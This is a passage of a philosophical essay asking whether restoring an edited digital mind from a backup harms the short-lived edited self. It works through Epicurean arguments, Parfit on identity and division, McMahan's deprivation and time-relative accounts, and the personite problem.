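# Time-relative interests and the harm of erasing a short-lived edited self

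## A digital mind is edited, runs for five days and is restored

Philosophers have long argued over whether death is bad for the one who dies, and how bad. They have argued separately over personal identity, which concerns what makes someone the same person from one year to the next and whether that sameness is why people care about their future. Both debates bear on digital minds, meaning conscious minds that run on computers and whose complete state an operator can save, copy and edit. Nobody has shown that such a mind exists. If one existed, its operator could change its motives, let it run for a few days, then stop it and restore the copy saved before the change. The question is whether this harms the edited mind, and how badly.

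Suppose a digital mind called Iris has twenty years of memories. On Monday an engineer saves her complete state (the backup) and then edits her motives. Iris runs in her new form for five days. On Saturday the engineer stops her, runs the backup in her place and deletes the edited state. This swap is the reversion. The pre-edit mind is Iris up to the moment of the backup, and the edited self is Iris from the edit until Saturday. The restored mind is the Iris who runs from the backup afterwards, and to her it still seems to be Monday.

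### A light edit and a deep edit

The light edit makes Iris somewhat less ambitious and gives her a new love of music, but leaves her friendships, convictions and memories as they were. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a similar change in a human patient, Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward circuit. Within six months his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild), and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II". Around the same time he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and for years afterwards he listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites, including the Beatles and the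 Rolling Stones.

Mr. B. is only one patient, and his confidence and mood changed along with his taste. He stopped liking Cash when the battery went flat, but nothing in the case report suggests that he forgot having liked him. This is an important difference from Iris, who loses both the liking and her memory of the week when she had it.

The deep edit replaces most of Iris's values and attachments but leaves her factual memories alone. She can still say who her oldest friend is and how they met, but she no longer cares much about the friend. The nearest human parallel is frontotemporal dementia. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, patients lose empathy and start to break social rules they had long kept, while their memory and sense of place remain comparatively intact; about half of them behave sociopathically. But the disease destroys capacities, whereas the edit gives Iris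 new values and leaves her as able to care about things as before.

People tend to think that a change of this kind affects identity more than a loss of memory does. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes an online survey in which Strohminger and Nichols presented people with cases, including a version of a brain transplant, and found that they regard moral traits as the most integral part of identity. *Putting your money where your self is* summarises a later study by the same researchers of patients with neurodegenerative diseases, in which changes in morality strongly influenced whether others saw a change of identity.

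These findings explain why people might say after the deep edit that this isn't Iris any more. They don't show that the remark is true, because it has two senses, which Derek Parfit distinguishes in *The Unimportance of Identity* using the example of a billiard ball. A white ball that is painted red is no longer qualitatively the same, but it is still numerically the same, meaning it is one and the same ball. Likewise, a woman whose character changed after an accident can be "no longer the same person" qualitatively and still be numerically the same woman.

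Both versions of the case include the same stipulations about Iris. She is conscious before the edit, after it and after the reversion, and she has well-being, so her life can go better or worse for her. These stipulations set aside the dispute over whether machines can have minds. She feels no pain at the reversion, so any harm has to lie in the loss itself. The edited self has something substantial to lose, because she would have run for another forty years if the engineer had left her alone.

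### A death, an episode of amnesia or a lost branch

It is hard to decide how to describe what happened on Saturday. Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), is also undecided about a similar case. Shriya, a conscious AI person, pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course.

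One might say that someone died, because a mind with its own thoughts and tastes existed until Saturday, when the engineer permanently stopped it. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), a proposal for how to treat AI systems that may be conscious, lends this view some support. It counts each running instance as a separate subject and treats a major update as possibly creating a new one, so the edited self and the restored mind would be different subjects. But the proposal adopts this as a working position with little argument, and it allows that instances which share information might form a larger whole.

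One could equally say that Iris has amnesia. She lived through the week and has forgotten it, much as people forget an evening after taking certain sleeping pills. Schwitzgebel considers this view of Shriya, who loses five months, and compares her restoration to a video-game character's return to a save point. The comparison fits less well the older the backup is. He thinks restoring Shriya from a backup made when she was five would be much more like death, and he asks whether death might then be a matter of degree.

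On the remaining description, Iris's life forked on Monday and one branch ended on Saturday. Schwitzgebel reaches the same idea by considering punishment. Suppose the original Shriya committed a crime in July. If someone had installed her March backup in a second body immediately, the second Shriya would have lived her own life alongside the first, and nobody would blame her for the first one's crime. The Shriya who wakes from the backup in August can argue that her case differs only in the delay.

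In Schwitzgebel's case of Shriya, an older backup, such as one from ten years ago, means both more lost time and a greater difference in character. Iris loses only five days, which sounds like very mild amnesia, but because of the deep edit, the mind that stops on Saturday has values that the restored mind hardly shares, which sounds more like a death.

Parfit would say that nobody needs to choose between the three descriptions. On his view, someone who knew everything about Iris's physical and mental states from Monday to Saturday would already know what happened, and the descriptions would be three ways of talking about the same events. He compares this to the case of a traveller who knows that he will be seasick on the Channel crossing and wonders whether seasickness counts as pain. The answer would only tell him about the word "pain". A patient who asks whether an operation will hurt,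 by contrast, does not yet know what he will feel. If Parfit is right, how bad the reversion is for the edited self must depend on the underlying facts, not on whether the reversion is called "death".

### Connectedness and continuity

The facts Parfit has in mind are mostly psychological links between a mind at one time and a mind at another. Psychological connectedness consists of the direct links. A man decides at breakfast to phone his sister, and in the evening he remembers the decision and phones her. The intention and the memory both connect him directly to himself that morning. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, also counts beliefs and character traits that persist. Connectedness comes in degrees. The man has thousands of such links to himself last week and far fewer to himself at age six.

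Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links, so it can connect two times in a life that share few direct links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of her first day at school, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered that day. A chain of memories therefore connects her to the child she was.

On Monday, the light edit breaks only a few of Iris's connections, while the deep edit breaks a great many, nearly all of them among her values and attachments. After the deep edit, it is mainly her memories that connect her to who she was earlier that day.

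Parfit and McMahan disagree about what has to cause a link between earlier and later mental states. In Parfit's early work, as McMahan reads him, it is enough that the later state closely resembles the earlier one, whatever produced it. McMahan requires both states to belong to the same functioning brain matter. He would see no reason to care about a perfect replica's future as he cares about his own, even if the replica were made at the moment his body was painlessly destroyed. Iris has no brain matter, so anyone applying McMahan's test to her must first decide what would stand in for it. If the stand-in is an unbroken run on a computer, the restored mind is a replica even of the pre-edit mind, because it starts from a file. The forty years the edited self lost would have passed the test, because she would have kept running.

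### Parfit's Division

Parfit rejected the assumption, which most people share, that they have special reason to care about one future person because that person will be them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) starts from that assumption. If it were right, we could ignore these links and just ask whether the edited self would still have existed in forty years' time. Parfit's best-known argument against it uses imaginary surgery.

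Suppose that either half of Parfit's brain could support an ordinary mental life by itself. In one operation, half of his brain has perished, and surgeons transplant the other half into the empty skull of a body just like his. People have survived strokes and injuries that left them with the use of only half their brain, and it seems that a person would go where his brain went, so Parfit survives this. In a second operation, which Parfit calls My Division, the surgeons transplant each half into a different body. Two people wake up, each with his character and seeming to remember his life.

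In *Personal identity and division*, Speaks (2018) lists four possible accounts of what has become of him: he survives as one of the two, as the other, as both, or not at all. He can't be both, since they are two people and he is one. Nothing could make him one of them in particular, because he stands in the same relation to each. (A believer in souls might reply that his soul lands in one of them by chance, but then the other has his whole psychology and still isn't him, which is odd.) The remaining answer is that he does not survive. Yet his relation to each of the two is the same as his relation to the one survivor of the first operation, which gave him everything he could want from survival. Parfit concludes that he has lost nothing that matters, even though neither of them is him.

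Speaks tests this conclusion with a numerical example. Suppose each transplant has a 0.6 chance of working, and the patient can have one or both attempted. With both, the chance that at least one person wakes up is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the chance that exactly one does is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A patient who cares about identity needs exactly one to wake, so he should turn down the second attempt because it lowers his chance from 0.6 to 0.48. It is hard to imagine anyone choosing this for themselves, let alone for someone they love.

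Parfit also argues more generally that identity just consists in facts about bodies and minds, so only those underlying facts can matter. Mark Johnston replies that the underlying facts could matter because they make up someone's identity. He adds that Parfit's reasoning would leave nothing important, since physicalists think that everything consists in facts about particles. Parfit answers that he meant a closer connection between facts. Someone who knew all the facts about continuity and understood the word "person" could work out who was who, but a list of particles wouldn't allow that. This answers Johnston's objection about particles better than it answers his first objection. The argument from division doesn't depend on this dispute, because it needs no premise about which facts underlie which. It does need the judgement that nothing is missing when both transplants succeed, and some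 readers will insist that the patient is missing.

If one accepts the argument, whether the edited self would still have been Iris in forty years no longer settles much. McMahan also concludes that identity is all-or-nothing while the links come in degrees, so it can be rational to care a great deal about one part of one's future and rather little about another.

To harm someone is to make things go worse for them, while to wrong someone is to treat them in a way they have a claim against. McMahan gives the example of killing a man who has one day left to live and would spend it in bed, which does him very little harm but is still seriously wrong.

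The first question is whether death harms anyone. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that it does not, and if he was right, there is no loss to measure. If he was wrong, the next questions are what the edited self loses and which lives to compare. The usual answer, the deprivation account, is that death is bad because it takes away good life that would have followed. McMahan's time-relative interest account discounts that loss when the victim has only weak links to the later self who would have enjoyed it, which raises the question of whether a five-day-old self has such weak links. Another question is how far the restored mind continues the edited self, which may have been living on what Parfit calls a branch line. These questions must be answered before estimating how the harm varies with the depth of the edit and the age of the backup, or weighing the edited self's claims against those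 of the pre-edit mind and the restored mind.

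## The Epicurean argument that erasure harms no one

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, tells his correspondent to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us. He offers this as a remedy for fear, since someone who believes it can enjoy a mortal life without longing for an endless one. The argument takes up only a few lines of the letter. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everything good or bad for a person involves that person's awareness.
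2. Death is the end of all awareness.
3. While a person exists, her death has not come, and once it has come, she no longer exists.
4. Therefore death is neither good nor bad for her, either before it comes or afterwards.

This argument has a gap, because something painless in itself can still be bad for someone through what it causes, as when a woman sees a stranger break an arm and feels upset for the rest of the day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills the gap with an assumption that Epicurus seems to have accepted: an event is bad for someone in this indirect way only if it causes her something bad in itself, which for Epicurus means pain. Death causes the dead person no pain. Dying may be painful, and therefore bad under this argument, but Iris felt nothing on Saturday.

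The added assumption is easy to doubt. An anaesthetic can be good for a patient simply because it prevents pain, and the same injection would be bad for her if it made her sleep through her daughter's wedding. Many philosophers also think unfulfilled desires are bad for people, whether or not they notice. If the edited self starts writing a string quartet on Wednesday and badly wants to finish it, the reversion frustrates that desire even though she never feels the frustration. An Epicurean can resist both points only by insisting that nothing counts except what a person feels.

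### Three requirements that people confuse

McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), separates three principles that might lie behind the argument:

- **Existence requirement:** a person can suffer a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs.
- **Narrow experience requirement:** an event can be bad for a person only if he experiences it as bad.
- **Wide experience requirement:** an event can be bad for a person only if it makes some difference to his conscious experience.

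The existence requirement and the narrow experience requirement each imply that death is harmless. The wide experience requirement doesn't, because death makes a very large difference to a person's experience by ending it. So someone who thinks only experiences matter can still believe that death is bad.

McMahan distinguishes the existence requirement from the narrow experience requirement with the case of a man on holiday on a remote island. On Friday his life's work collapses at home. The news can't reach the island until Monday, and on Sunday a shark kills him. According to the narrow experience requirement, the collapse was no misfortune for him because he never found out about it, whereas the existence requirement allows that it was, because he was alive when it happened.

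McMahan rejects the narrow experience requirement because of familiar cases such as that of a man who believes that people love and admire him when they ridicule him behind his back. He challenges the existence requirement by moving the collapse to just after the shark attack. It is hard to believe that so short a delay turns a terrible misfortune into none at all. He suspects that the requirement is a generalisation from ordinary misfortunes, such as toothache, which nobody can have without existing. Death differs from these because it removes the sufferer, so it is unsurprising that death fails a test based on them.

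A strict Epicurean will answer that the collapse was no misfortune on Friday either. But McMahan points out that this answer depends on the narrow experience requirement, which also implies that the ridiculed man has nothing to complain of. Giving up the existence requirement raises a problem too, because if people can suffer misfortunes when they no longer exist, slander may harm the dead. McMahan thinks the only way to avoid this is to adopt a view, such as hedonism, that includes the wide experience requirement.

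### Applying the argument to Iris

Suppose the restored mind is a different individual from the edited self. Then the edited self doesn't exist from Saturday onwards, and someone else runs in her place. She is no longer there to suffer a misfortune, so Epicurus's argument applies in full.

Suppose that they are the same individual. Iris exists before, during and after Saturday's reversion, so it wasn't her death, and the existence requirement gives no reason to deny that it harmed her. The wide experience requirement gives none either, because the reversion changes what she goes on to experience. She would have spent years listening to music, and after Saturday she no longer cares for it. Only the narrow experience requirement could rule out harm, because to the restored Iris it still seems to be Monday, and she misses nothing.

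*Death* (Nagel, 1970) describes a man in a similar position. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies the few desires he has left. The man doesn't mind, yet most people would think the injury was a severe misfortune for him. If they are right, the narrow experience requirement is false and an unfelt loss can harm someone who still exists. The restored Iris has lost much less than this man, since she is as capable as she was before the edit. His case therefore suggests that the reversion could have harmed her, but not that it harmed her much.

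The existence requirement allows for harm on one of these suppositions and rules it out on the other, which is awkward if Parfit is right that they describe the same events in different words. An Epicurean who agrees with Parfit would do better to rely on the narrow experience requirement, which rules out harm on both, and accept that Nagel's injured man has suffered no misfortune.

None of these principles depends on the victim's age. Suppose the engineer had instead deleted the pre-edit mind, with her twenty years of memories, along with every backup. She would have felt nothing, and no subject would have remained. If Epicurus's argument shows that erasure doesn't harm the edited self, it also shows that deletion wouldn't harm the pre-edit mind, and that a healthy woman of thirty isn't harmed when someone kills her painlessly in her sleep. McMahan notes that the argument threatens the belief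 that killing is wrong, for the same reasons that it threatens the belief that death is fearful. So the engineer can't cite Epicurus to excuse himself and also agree that deleting the older Iris would have gravely harmed her. If the edited self's youth makes a difference, it must do so for some other reason, such as weak links between her and her future.

### When the harm occurs

Epicurus's third premise also raises what philosophers call the timing problem for people who reject his conclusion. A stubbed toe is bad for someone while it hurts. If death is bad for the person who dies, there should presumably also be a time when she is worse off because of it, but it is hard to find one.

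Luper, in *Mortal Harm* (2007), thinks that the harm comes before death. A person has interests now that future events can advance or set back. If the edited self wants on Wednesday to finish her quartet, and the engineer is going to stop her on Saturday, then it is already true on Wednesday that she will never finish it. Luper would say that this fact makes her worse off on Wednesday, though she doesn't know it. He answers the worry that Saturday's reversion would have to act backward in time by saying that it causes nothing on Wednesday and only makes something true about the future. But this doesn't answer David Velleman's objection, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that how well someone is doing now is a fact about the present and doesn't depend on how things turn out. The edited self may be having a wonderful Wednesday, and it is odd to say that she is doing worse than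 an identical mind whose engineer will leave her running.

Ben Bradley holds, as Luper reports it, that death harms a person after she dies, at exactly those times when she would otherwise have been living a life worth living. For the edited self, these would be the good times in the forty years after Saturday. Luper objects that nothing can be harmed at a time unless its well-being could rise or fall at that time. Having no friends isn't bad for a shoe, because a shoe can't fare well or badly, and neither can a dead person or a deleted mind. Bradley's defenders can stipulate that the dead have a well-being of zero, but it isn't clear why a corpse would have a well-being of zero when a shoe has no level of well-being at all.

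This objection fails if the restored mind and the edited self are the same individual. Iris is then alive for all forty years and can fare well or badly throughout them. Her case would be like another of Luper's examples, in which an enemy orders that someone be drugged unconscious for a month. We would naturally say that the order harms the victim during that month, when he can't go about his life.

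Nagel thinks that the harm need not occur at a definite time, even though the person who suffers it exists at one. Many facts about people have no definite time. For example, Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, but it makes no sense to ask when. Luper objects that this rejects Epicurus's challenge without meeting it, and he would accept Nagel's view only as a last resort. William Grey tries to make the view less mysterious by saying that the harm falls within a period with blurred edges. But such a period still has to come before, during or after death, so Grey also needs one of the other answers, and he chooses the period after death.

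A better defense of harm without a date uses a view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which "her death was bad for her" means that her life as a whole contained less well-being than it would have otherwise. That comparison of totals, like the fact that six is less than seven, isn't true at one time and false at another. If the edited self's life would have gone much better with forty more good years, she seems to have lost something. An Epicurean may insist that real harms always have dates, but the lack of a date is weak evidence that she lost nothing.

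### The time before the edit

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, gave a further argument. Cyr, in *Prenatal and Posthumous Nonexistence*, quotes the passage in which he asks readers to look back at the ages before their birth and treat them as a mirror of the time after their death. Nobody finds anything grim in those ages. Cyr sets out the argument as follows:

1. A person's nonexistence before birth is not bad for her.
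2. There is no relevant difference, as regards badness, between nonexistence before birth and nonexistence after death.
3. Therefore death is not bad for the person who dies.

If the edit created a new individual, the argument applies to her directly. Nobody pities the edited self for not existing on the Sunday before the edit, and Lucretius would ask why anyone should pity her for not existing on the Sunday after the reversion.

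Nagel replies that the two Sundays differ because a person could have died later than she did, but anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Her death therefore deprives her of the years after it, while the years before her birth were never available to her. *Brueckner and Fischer on the Evil of Death* identifies two assumptions behind this reply: that a person could have come only from the egg and sperm she did come from, and that they could have produced her only at about the time they did.

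The assumption about timing looks doubtful even for human beings. Cyr gives the example of a fertilised egg that a clinic freezes for years before thawing. The clinic could have thawed it sooner, and it seems the same person would then have been born sooner.

The reply is weaker still for the edited self. The engineer could have made the same edit a week earlier. He would have started from the same mind, minus one week of memories, and produced someone with the same friends, history and new love of music. He could also have saved Iris, prepared the edited state and left it on a disk for a week before running it. The edited self could then have begun a week sooner with exactly the same memories, like the person from the frozen egg. If she had begun a week sooner and the engineer had still stopped her on the same Saturday, she would have had twelve days of life instead of five. This seems possible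 unless one assumes without argument that a mind can't begin at any other time.

Frederik Kaufman defends a revised version of Nagel's reply. In Cyr's account, Kaufman distinguishes a "thin" person, meaning whatever makes someone the same human being from birth to death, from a "thick" person, which includes her memories, values and character. He concedes that the thin person might have been born earlier. But a woman born a century earlier would have had a different upbringing, different friends and a different outlook, so the thick person couldn't have existed then, and Kaufman thinks the thick person is the one we care about. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Death Bad?* (2020) makes the point with the example of a man who can imagine his life story continuing past tomorrow but could hardly have met his wife before she was born.

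Cyr is unsure that people care only about the thick person. Many people wish they had grown up with wealthier parents, though this would have given them quite different characters. The edited self is a more direct problem for Kaufman, because starting her a week earlier would have left nearly all of her biography intact. His reply is more plausible for earlier edits. If the same changes had been made ten years earlier, the resulting mind would have lacked half of Iris's memories and perhaps some of her friends, and would plausibly have been someone else.

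The edited self could therefore have existed at least a little earlier, and a defender of the deprivation account can accept that starting late may have deprived her of a week. Fred Feldman recommends this response in the human case. He would rather try to regard late birth as bad than stop regarding early death as bad. Cyr finds that less plausible than the Epicurean conclusion itself, but his objection has less force here because she lost only a week by starting late and lost forty years by ending early.

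Nagel doubted his reply to Lucretius because of an example that Robert Nozick suggested to him. In the example, people grow from spores that exist for ages before they hatch, and no spore lasts more than a hundred years after its natural hatching time. Someone then finds a way to hatch spores early, which gives people lives of thousands of years. A person whose spore hatched at the usual time could regret all the years she missed, but Nagel thinks she wouldn't feel about them as people feel about death. An edited state waiting on a disk is much like one of these spores. Nagel concluded that an account based only on lost possibilities leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness, and that Lucretius's argument still needed an answer.

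### The bias toward the future

Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer offer an answer that doesn't depend on whether anyone could have been born earlier. In their thought experiment, as Cyr describes it, a patient wakes up in a hospital that is testing a drug that gives people an hour of intense pleasure and then makes them forget it. The nurse says that the patient either took the drug yesterday or will take it tomorrow, and goes to check. Most people would hope to be taking it tomorrow, because they care about future pleasures and are indifferent to past ones.

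Death takes away future pleasures, while a late birth takes away only past ones. On Saturday morning, the edited self would care a great deal about the next forty years and hardly at all about an extra week before the edit. This explains why the two losses would seem so different to her, even if both were possible.

Critics deny that this refutes Lucretius. Feldman argues that the principle can be read in several ways and fails on all of them. In *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity*, Cyr reports Jens Johansson's objection to the original version of the principle, which relied on what people actually care about. Suppose a man has trained himself not to care about the prospect of pain, though he would care very much if someone tortured him. It is still good for him that nobody tortures him. Brueckner and Fischer now say that death is bad because it takes away future pleasures that it is *rational*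 to care about.

Johansson replies that if he had been born earlier, it would have been rational for him to care about the earlier pleasures too. Fischer and Brueckner answer that this judges the pleasures from a different time. They think the judgment should depend on what it is rational for a person to care about at her actual point in time, when those years are past. Duncan Purves worries that Cyr's own defence of them assumes, contrary to this answer, that if it is rational to care about something at one time, it is rational at every time. Cyr replies that he doesn't need that principle and that it is false anyway. A man who dislikes hoppy beer now may love it in a few years, and only then will it be rational for him to care about having one.

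This exchange defends the consistency of the view, but an Epicurean can still ask why the bias is rational. The drug case shows only that people have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit thought people would be better off without it, because those near death could take comfort in past pleasures. Deng (2015) tries to justify the bias by arguing that experiences have less value in themselves once they are past, which requires a real difference between past and future that many philosophers reject. A more modest justification is that people have plans, and nobody can carry out a plan in the past. The edited self can't use an extra week before the edit to finish a quartet she began on Wednesday. This gives her some reason to care more about the week ahead, though it doesn't show that the lost week behind her was worth nothing.

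### What an Epicurean can still say

Suppose the engineer tells the edited self on Thursday that he will revert her on Saturday, and she spends two days in dread. An Epicurean can agree that this harms her, because dread is painful and she exists while she feels it. But Epicurus argues that it is groundless to dread something that causes no distress when it arrives. An Epicurean would also have to say that the reversion wouldn't harm her at all if the engineer kept it secret, which many people will see as a reason to doubt the view.

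Epicurus denies that his view leaves people with no reason to go on living. He says that a wise person neither rejects life nor fears its end, and he mocks people who claim it is best to die as soon as possible but don't act on it. He also says that a wise person wants the most pleasant life, not merely the longest, just as someone choosing food doesn't simply take the biggest portion. This explains how to choose between lives but not why the edited self should prefer forty more pleasant years to none.

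One possible reason to stay alive comes from what Bernard Williams called categorical desires, which don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life has such a reason, because he can help her if he lives. An Epicurean could accept this reason, since the father wants to live for her sake and needn't think his own death would be bad for him. The edited self might likewise want to live because she wants the quartet to exist.

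McMahan offers the Epicurean a more general answer, which he calls the reconciliation strategy. Someone who might have died five years ago, and has had a good life since, has benefited from living on, and she exists to receive that benefit. So continued life can be good for a person even if the existence requirement prevents death from being bad for her. The natural objection is that if living on is good, not living on must be worse. McMahan replies that this holds when a person exists in both outcomes, and that there is no reason to extend it to cases in which she exists in only one.

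On this view, erasing the edited self is still bad because it prevents something that would have been good for someone, though it isn't bad *for her*. McMahan calls this kind of badness "quasi-impersonal" and thinks it is enough to explain why killing is wrong and why fearing death isn't irrational. The Epicurean could then still conclude that erasure harms no one, but this would not bring the comfort it was supposed to, and the edited self would have grounds for her dread on Thursday.

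Another problem is that death would then be bad, McMahan says, in the same way as it is bad when someone who would have had a good life never comes into existence. If so, it is hard to see why one good life couldn't make up for the loss of another. The reversion ends the edited self's future, but it also starts the restored mind, who may have forty equally good years ahead of her. An Epicurean who reasons like this could object strongly to deleting Iris altogether and still find nothing bad in replacing one version of her with another.

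## What the edited self is deprived of, and whose life is compared

Nagel argued in 1970 that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, and Feldman later developed this deprivation account into a comparison between two whole lives. McMahan, in *Foreword*, which opens a collection of essays on the harm of death, calls Feldman's version the life comparative account. It measures the harm of dying at a particular time like this:

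harm = value of the life she would have had if she had not died then − value of the life she actually has

Both terms are values of whole lives, so the formula avoids the timing problem. A negative result means the death was good for her, as it may be for a patient who would otherwise have spent a few more days in agony. Ben Bradley's view, which places the harm after death, gives the same total if the dead have a well-being of zero.

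Nagel wrote that death, however inevitable, cuts off indefinitely many possible goods. McMahan objects that people can imagine bad futures as easily as good ones, so imaginable futures give no more reason to call a death bad than to call it good. He also argues that if every death were an infinite loss, it would be hard to explain why dying at thirty is usually worse than dying at eighty. He therefore compares death with what would actually have happened without it, which for most people is a limited number of further years before they died of something else.

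### Forty units or none

Suppose each year of Iris's life is worth one unit of well-being, whether she is edited or not. Five days are then worth 5/365 of a unit, or about 0.014. The edited self would have run for another forty years without the reversion, and the restored mind will run for forty years after it.

If the edited self is a distinct individual, her life began on Monday. Her life is worth 0.014 units with the reversion and would have been worth 40.014 without it. She loses 40 units, as much as a healthy adult loses by dying with forty good years ahead of her.

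If Iris is one individual throughout, the calculation starts twenty years earlier. Without the reversion, her life would have been worth 20 + 0.014 + 40 = 60.014 units. The reversion takes nothing from this total, because she did live through the five days, even though she has forgotten them, and forty good years still follow. It could hardly make those days much less valuable by wasting five days' work, even if one applies McMahan's view that death is worse when it makes the victim's efforts pointless.

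The two results also differ when the edit makes Iris's life better or worse. In the table, each of the restored mind's years is worth one unit, and the value of the edited years varies.

| Value of one edited year | Loss if the edited self is a distinct individual | Loss if Iris is one individual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 | −8 (a gain) |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 48 | 8 |

In the first row, the reversion benefits Iris if she is one individual throughout, but it is a disaster for the edited self if she isn't. An engineer who restores the backup because the edit made Iris unhappier may feel sure that he is helping her. If the edited years would still have been worth living, though, he is right only if the edited self and the restored Iris are the same person.

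Unlike the Epicurean view, the deprivation account implies that replacing one version of Iris with another can be bad. If the restored mind is a different person from the edited self, its forty good years don't make up for the edited self's loss, just as one person's birth doesn't make up for another's death.

A difference of forty units is a lot to rest on a question of identity, particularly if Parfit is right that the question may have no deep answer. Resting it there also produces a strange jump in the harm if deep enough edits create a new individual and lighter ones don't. There would then be two edits, differing by perhaps a single preference. Reverting one would deprive somebody of forty years, while reverting the other would deprive nobody of anything. It is hard to believe that one preference could matter so much.

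### Can five days of a life be a victim?

A third possible victim is the stretch of Iris's life from Monday to Saturday. Even if Iris is one individual throughout, one might say that this stretch is a thing in its own right and that the reversion harms it.

Some metaphysicians already believe in such things. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, describes the "worm theory", on which people last through time by having different parts at different times, much as they extend through space by having different parts in different places. On this theory, a person is a series of momentary stages joined by psychological links, with no linked stage left out. The theory also allows for shorter series within that one, which Mark Johnston calls *personites*. *Perdurantism, Fecklessness + the Veil* gives the example of a personite exactly like a certain person except that it ends an hour before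 she does.

If the edited week can be a victim merely because it is a stretch of a mental life, so can any other five days of anyone's life. Johnston argues that this would undermine ordinary morality. In his example, a man spends a miserable month learning Hungarian before a summer in Budapest. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* gives the name "Shorty" to the personite that exists only during that month, who does nothing but struggle with Hungarian and never sees Budapest. If Shorty has the moral status of a person, the man has treated him appallingly. Eric Olson raises the same problem in *Ethics and the generous ontology* (2010): a sacrifice for tomorrow may serve a person's interests, but not those of a being who coincides with her only today.

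The obvious response is that Shorty isn't the kind of thing that has moral status. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument that he is:

1. Every person has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, either both have moral status or neither does.
3. For every personite, there could have been a person exactly like it.
4. Therefore every personite has moral status.

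Johnston supports the third premise by imagining a person who springs fully formed from a chemical swamp and later dies suddenly. Digital minds would make the premise easier to accept. The engineer could load an old save of Iris onto a second machine, feed it the same inputs she received in an ordinary week, and delete it after five days. The copy's life would be just like five days of Iris's past, and most people who accept that Iris has moral status would say that the copy has it too.

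Kowalczyk replies with the example of Tibbles, a cat with a tail. All of Tibbles except the tail is just like a possible tailless cat, but nobody thinks it is a second cat. He suggests that whether something is a cat depends on what it is like in itself, except that a duplicate of a cat needn't be a cat if it is part of one. Moral status could work the same way. He isn't sure that this is the right exception, because it gives wrong results for properties such as being a misshapen cat, but some exception of this kind seems necessary whatever one thinks about personites. On this reply, five ordinary days of Iris's life don't add a victim, because they are part of Iris. If she is one individual throughout, the edited week doesn't add a victim either.

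Johnston also argues that a personite differs from a possible person only in being part of a longer series, and that this difference is too trivial to matter. Kowalczyk answers that one can reverse the argument. If persons matter and personites don't, being part of a longer series matters, even though it seems trivial when considered alone. He compares it to the thickness of a nerve fibre, which would seem trivial until we discovered that pain is the firing of one type of fibre and not of a slightly thicker type.

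Kaiserman instead gives up the worm theory in favour of stage theory, on which a person is a momentary stage, and what will happen to her is what happens to later stages that stand in the right relation to her. No stretch of a life is then a person, whether it lasts five days or eighty years, so the premise about duplicates fails. Denying that people have temporal parts would not be enough. As *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* points out, the problem also arises for anyone who thinks that shorter-lived things can coincide with a person without being parts of her. Stage theory still leaves open what Iris stood to lose on Friday, because that depends on which later stages stand in the right relation to her. Kaiserman thinks a theory of personal identity should specify this relation.

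*Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) proposes instead that people's beliefs about themselves help determine where they begin and end. This works for the man who learns Hungarian, since he thinks of himself as someone who will go to Budapest. It works less well for Iris, because the engineer can edit her beliefs about herself. If he made her believe that her life began on Monday, he might turn a harmless reversion into a death, and if he made her believe that she would wake up as the restored mind, he might make the reversion harmless again.

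These replies differ, but each would explain why nobody wrongs Shorty. They also allow for an important difference between Shorty and the edited self. When Shorty's month ends, the man goes to Budapest and speaks Hungarian there, but after Saturday nobody remembers the edited week or carries out the plans Iris made in it. If the edited self has a complaint, it comes from this break and not from the mere fact that we can pick out five days of a life and name them. And if the five-day stretch could not have been longer without being a different stretch, the formula cannot compare it with a longer life of its own, so even a believer in personites would struggle to say what it lost.

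David Lewis's account of division, as Kowalczyk presents it, implies a different victim. Lewis thinks that when one person divides into two, there were two people all along, who shared a body until they separated. Iris's life forks at the backup. One branch is her first twenty years plus the edited week, and the other is the same twenty years plus everything after the reversion. If Lewis's account applies here, one of two people died on Saturday, and she lost 60.014 − 20.014 = 40 units. Oddly, this means that the number of people who were Iris on the Sunday before the edit depended on what the engineer would do six days later.

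### When the end was already scheduled

In the case so far, the edited self would have had forty more years. Suppose instead that the edit was a five-day trial from the start, or that somebody else had arranged to restore the backup the following week. The engineer might then seem to have taken very little from her.

McMahan discusses human deaths with the same structure. In one example, Mort dies of cancer at thirty, and the immediate cause is a haemorrhage. If he had never had cancer, he would have lived a long life, so his death was a tragedy. If he had merely escaped the haemorrhage, he would have died in agony a few days later, so his death may have been a mercy. The phrase "if he had not died" could refer to either alternative.

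McMahan uses two more cases to choose. In one, a bus kills Joe, who is 29 and unknowingly has a disease that would have killed him within two months. In the other, a soldier called Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, Boris would have shot the officer a few seconds later. It seems right that the bus deprived Joe of only two months, but absurd that Ivan deprived the officer of only a few seconds.

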